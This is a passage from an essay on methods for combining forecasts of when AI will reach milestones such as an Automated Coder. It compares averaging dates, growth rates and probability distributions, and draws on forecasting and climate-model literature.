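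If the date from each anchor has a typical error of two years, two such dates would typically be 2.8 years apart with independent errors and 1.3 years apart with a correlation of 0.8. In the simplified calculations, Kokotajlo's uplift and horizon dates were a month apart if doublings get easier. Such a close match could be luck, or the typical error could be much smaller than two years, or the errors could be nearly the same.

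The match doesn't show which of the last two possibilities is true. The variance among a set of forecasts is, on average, σ²(1 − ρ), which measures only the part of the error that they don't share. A small spread means that the unshared errors are probably small, but it gives no information about the shared error. If the forecaster is sure that the overall error is about two years, a close match is evidence that the errors are highly correlated, and so that three anchors are worth little more than one.

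The three dates could share a large error because they all depend on the same projection of effective compute. If that projection is too fast, all three will be too early. One person also guessed the inputs for all three, and already had a view about when the Automated Coder would arrive.

Dates seem to vary more between people than between scales. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same model and the same kind of anchor, but their medians were two years apart. In August, Kokotajlo's three anchors gave nearly the same date. In *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* (2004), Winkler and Clemen studied a different task, estimating correlations, and found that averaging over more experts or more methods can improve accuracy, with diminishing returns.

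Kokotajlo's claim was modest. He worked out none of the dates in advance, so he is unlikely to have deliberately tuned them to match. But the match between the dates would not support a much narrower forecast, because a correlation of 0.8 would justify reducing the typical error by only about 7%. The project revised its dates again in November.

If the anchors really were independent, averaging them would give too little weight to their agreement. Suppose everyone starts with an estimate of ten years, and two forecasters each find separate evidence that points to two years and deserves as much weight as the starting estimate. Each forecaster will now say six years, so their average is also six, but someone with both pieces of evidence would say (10 + 2 + 2)/3, or about 4.7 years. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* calls averages inefficient. But moving further from the starting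 estimate than the average does is dangerous when the evidence overlaps, because it counts the same evidence twice.

### Averaging waits, growth rates or probabilities

An average forecast also depends on which quantity is averaged. Suppose a milestone is eight doublings away. One forecaster expects four doublings a year and a wait of two years, and another expects one doubling a year and a wait of eight. The average wait is five years. The average growth rate is 2.5 doublings a year, which gives a wait of 3.2 years.

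Both answers are possible. If AI covers half of the doublings at the fast rate and half at the slow rate, the wait is one year plus four years, or five in total. If it spends half of the time at each rate, the wait is 3.2 years. But if one forecaster is right and the other is wrong, the wait will be either two years or eight.

The choice of what to average also affects the real figures. METR's doubling times of 89 and 196 days gave October 2027 and June 2029 for the 167-hour milestone. Averaging the two waits gives August 2028, while averaging the numbers of doublings per year gives April 2028.

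Single dates also leave out uncertainty, so it's better to combine whole probability distributions. One of the two common methods, a mixture, averages the probabilities that the forecasters give to each date. The other, quantile averaging, averages the dates by which each forecaster sees a 10% chance of the milestone having been reached, then does the same for 20%, 50% and so on. Averaging only the medians is the 50% step of this method.

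*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* shows that the two methods always give the same mean, but that quantile averaging gives a narrower distribution. The difference can be enormous. Suppose the forecasts of two and eight years each have a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of nine months. Both combined forecasts have a mean of five years:

| | First forecast | Second forecast | Mixture | Quantile average |
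|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean wait | 2 years | 8 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| Standard deviation | 0.75 years | 0.75 years | 3.1 years | 0.75 years |
| Chance of arrival within 3 years | 91% | Almost none | 45% | 0.4% |
| Chance of arrival between years 4 and 6 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 82% |

Quantile averaging gives an 82% chance to a period that both forecasters consider almost impossible. A government that needs three years to prepare would conclude that it has plenty of time, but a mixture of the two forecasts gives a 45% chance that AI reaches the milestone before the preparations are finished.

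The mixture has the same mean, which is just as misleading. Its median is hardly better, because it is very sensitive to the weights. The median is three years with 55% of the weight on the early forecast, but seven years with 45%. A reader who sees only the median could mistake a small change of opinion about the weights for important news about AI.

The methods also respond differently as time passes. If AI has not reached the milestone after four years, the early forecast was almost certainly wrong, and the mixture's remaining probability moves to around year eight. The quantile average would still put the median just after year five. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar problem, forecasting the first hard freeze of autumn from two sets of weather simulations. One of its methods, hazard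 blending, combines the two sets' estimates of the chance of a freeze on each day, given that none has happened yet. Simulations stop counting once their predicted freeze date has passed, so forecasts of an early freeze lose influence over time.

Some of the weather simulations end before any freeze, and Cunen and colleagues count these as "not yet" instead of inventing a date. AI forecasts need the same treatment if they allow that the milestone may never arrive. A forecaster who gives that outcome a 10% chance has no mean date, but can still give the probability that the milestone arrives by any given year.

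### The case against mixtures

A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, the events they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that a mixture, or weighted average, of different calibrated forecasts is never calibrated itself.

Suppose an event happens half the time. One forecaster always says 50%. Another has better information and says either 90% or 10%, and the event then happens 90% or 10% of the time. Both are calibrated, but their average is 70% or 30%, which is too cautious because it dilutes the better forecaster's information. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) discusses ways to correct this for whole distributions, including a formula that reshapes the averaged distribution. Fitting the formula requires past forecasts and outcomes, which AI forecasters don't have.

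The extra width is useful if the original forecasts were too narrow. Wang and colleagues report that a mixture can be better calibrated than its parts when the parts are overconfident, though it may remain overconfident if the parts all agree. Halstead suspected that the AI Futures model was overconfident, so a wider combined forecast may help here.

The evidence on quantile averaging is mixed. Wang and colleagues report that its proponents found support for it in both theory and data. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, tested it on 49 studies of expert judgement and found that it produced ranges that were too narrow. A statistical test at the 5% level would reject the averaged quantiles as inaccurate in 28 of the studies, compared with the two or three rejections expected by chance.

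Whether to average forecasts or combine them in a mixture depends on why they differ. If two laboratories measure the time horizon of one AI model and get slightly different results, each result is a noisy estimate of the same true value, so a value in the middle is a sensible guess. If one forecaster thinks the fast growth since 2024 will last and another thinks it was temporary, the middle may be the least likely outcome, and a mixture of their forecasts represents the disagreement better.

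The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* makes a similar argument about single probabilities. If one expert gives an event a 10% chance, another gives it 1%, and you don't know whom to trust, averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%. A popular alternative, the geometric mean of the odds, gives about 3.2%. Someone preparing for an unexpectedly early milestone would plan for almost twice the risk if they averaged the probabilities.

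### Which gaps to correct and which to weight

Neither method should be used when the gap between two dates comes from a mistake. Using consistent inputs moved the compute forecast from August 2029 to September 2028. Averaging those two dates gives February 2029, which keeps half the error.

Differences in definition also need correcting. The expert survey's medians for two definitions of AGI are 2047 and 2116, and their average, around 2081, is not an estimate for either definition.

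If forecasters agree on the milestone, the units and the data but still give different dates, the dates are worth combining in a weighted average, because the gap reflects rival hypotheses about the world. The table sorts some of the gaps found so far.

| Cause of the gap | Size | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| One forecast uses 50% reliability and the other 80% | 10 months | Choose one milestone |
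| Compute growth and conversion rate come from inconsistent sources | 11 months | Recalculate with one source |
| The horizon trend since 2024 continues, or the trend since 2019 does | 20 months | Weight the hypotheses |
| Doublings stay equally hard, or each is 10% easier (one-year threshold) | 12 months | Weight the hypotheses |
| An Automated Coder needs a one-year horizon, or a 125-year one | 28 months | Weight, if both forecasters mean the same milestone |

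The threshold row is the hardest to classify. Kokotajlo and Lifland define an Automated Coder the same way but disagree about how well METR's tasks represent real work, which is a factual disagreement. If Lifland had been thinking of a more capable system, the same gap would come from different definitions, and they would need to agree on one definition before combining their estimates.

Weights should apply to hypotheses rather than scales, because the gaps worth weighting come from differences between hypotheses. A forecaster who believes that doublings will get easier should get the same date on the horizon scale and on the ECI. Giving "the horizon date" 40% and "the ECI date" 60% makes little sense when the same hypothesis might produce both. Cotra's weights avoided this problem because they all applied to thresholds on one scale.

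### The same argument about climate models

Climate scientists have debated this question for longer. Summaries of projections from different climate models have often given every model equal weight, a practice Reto Knutti questioned in *The End of Model Democracy?* (2010). Models differ in quality, and many share ideas or even computer code, so equal weighting gives groups of similar models too much influence. Unequal weights are also hard to justify, because scientists disagree about which tests of past performance show that a model will be right about the distant future.

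In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), the philosopher Wendy Parker argued that agreement between climate models would be strong evidence for a prediction if at least one of the models were likely to be right, or if the models would probably have disagreed had the prediction been false. She concluded that nobody had shown that current models met either condition, so their agreement alone did not justify much more confidence in the prediction.

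The AI Futures anchors meet her conditions no better. Nobody has shown that at least one anchor is likely to give the right date. If the model's projection of effective compute were too fast, the three anchors would probably still agree with each other, since they all depend on that projection.

A component that several forecasts share may still be correct. Climate models share basic physics that scientists have tested in many other ways, and the case for global warming doesn't depend on agreement between models. The shared parts of AI forecasts vary much more in quality. METR has measured the growth of time horizons fairly directly up to about 16 hours, but nobody has tested whether that growth will continue to 167 hours, or what a system at 167 hours could do in a company.

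In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) view agreement more favourably. They observe that expert surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI, and they think this consistency "strengthens the signal", although all the methods have serious limitations. These methods differ more than the AI Futures anchors do, but they are still unlikely to be independent, because survey respondents and market traders can read the compute-based forecasts and see the same new AI models. Sarma and colleagues also report that people with similar training often reach very different conclusions from the same data, so shared information doesn't guarantee shared errors.

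### Alternatives to an average

One alternative is to combine all the scales in a single statistical model. The model would treat each benchmark score and METR result as a noisy measurement of an AI system's ability, and estimate the conversion curves from all the data together. For each simulated future, it would draw one growth path, one set of conversion curves and one threshold, and calculate one date from them. Because each simulation would use a single set of conversion curves, the average would not include inconsistent forecasts. A measurement that affects several scales would also count only once.

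The joint model requires the forecaster to write down the conversion curves, even though there is little evidence about their shape beyond today's models. A mistake in the central equation would affect every simulation, and the result might look more precise than a set of conflicting forecasts. But averaging two finished dates also relies on a conversion curve, without stating it. The joint model makes that assumption visible, and a forecaster can run it with several different equations.

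Another option is to weight forecasts by their past accuracy. Bates and Granger proposed weights in inverse proportion to past squared errors, so a method with a typical error of one year would get four times the weight of a method with a typical error of two. They also derived the best possible weights when the correlations are known. In practice, simple averages often do better than these weights, a result researchers call the forecast combination puzzle. Wang and colleagues explain that estimating the weights introduces errors, and that a change in the process being forecast can make old weights useless. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* also notes that simple methods perform well when there is little history for judging skill.

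AI forecasters have a very short track record. They can check within months whether a scale's trend predicted the next model's score, but that doesn't show whether a 167-hour horizon or a 20-fold uplift marks the milestone. Supporters of weighting by past accuracy can fairly reply that a method that fails over six months deserves less trust over two years. Forecasts of intermediate milestones, which Sarma and colleagues want more of, would gradually provide a better record.

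The remaining option is to publish the dates separately, each with its assumptions. In the audit, Costa favours a range of measures, each with a stated role, over one replacement scale. Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios instead of planning around a single date. Separate dates let a reader see that a return to the pre-2024 pace would delay the milestone, and watch for signs of that slowdown.

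The best objection to leaving out the weights is that people who have to act can't avoid weighting the scenarios. A company deciding whether to spend money on safety measures this year has to judge how likely the early dates are, even if it never writes down a number. If the forecaster doesn't give weights, readers who probably know less about the evidence have to choose their own. The forecaster can correct the inconsistencies, give the date under each remaining hypothesis, and also publish the mixture with its weights, so that readers who disagree with the weights can change them.
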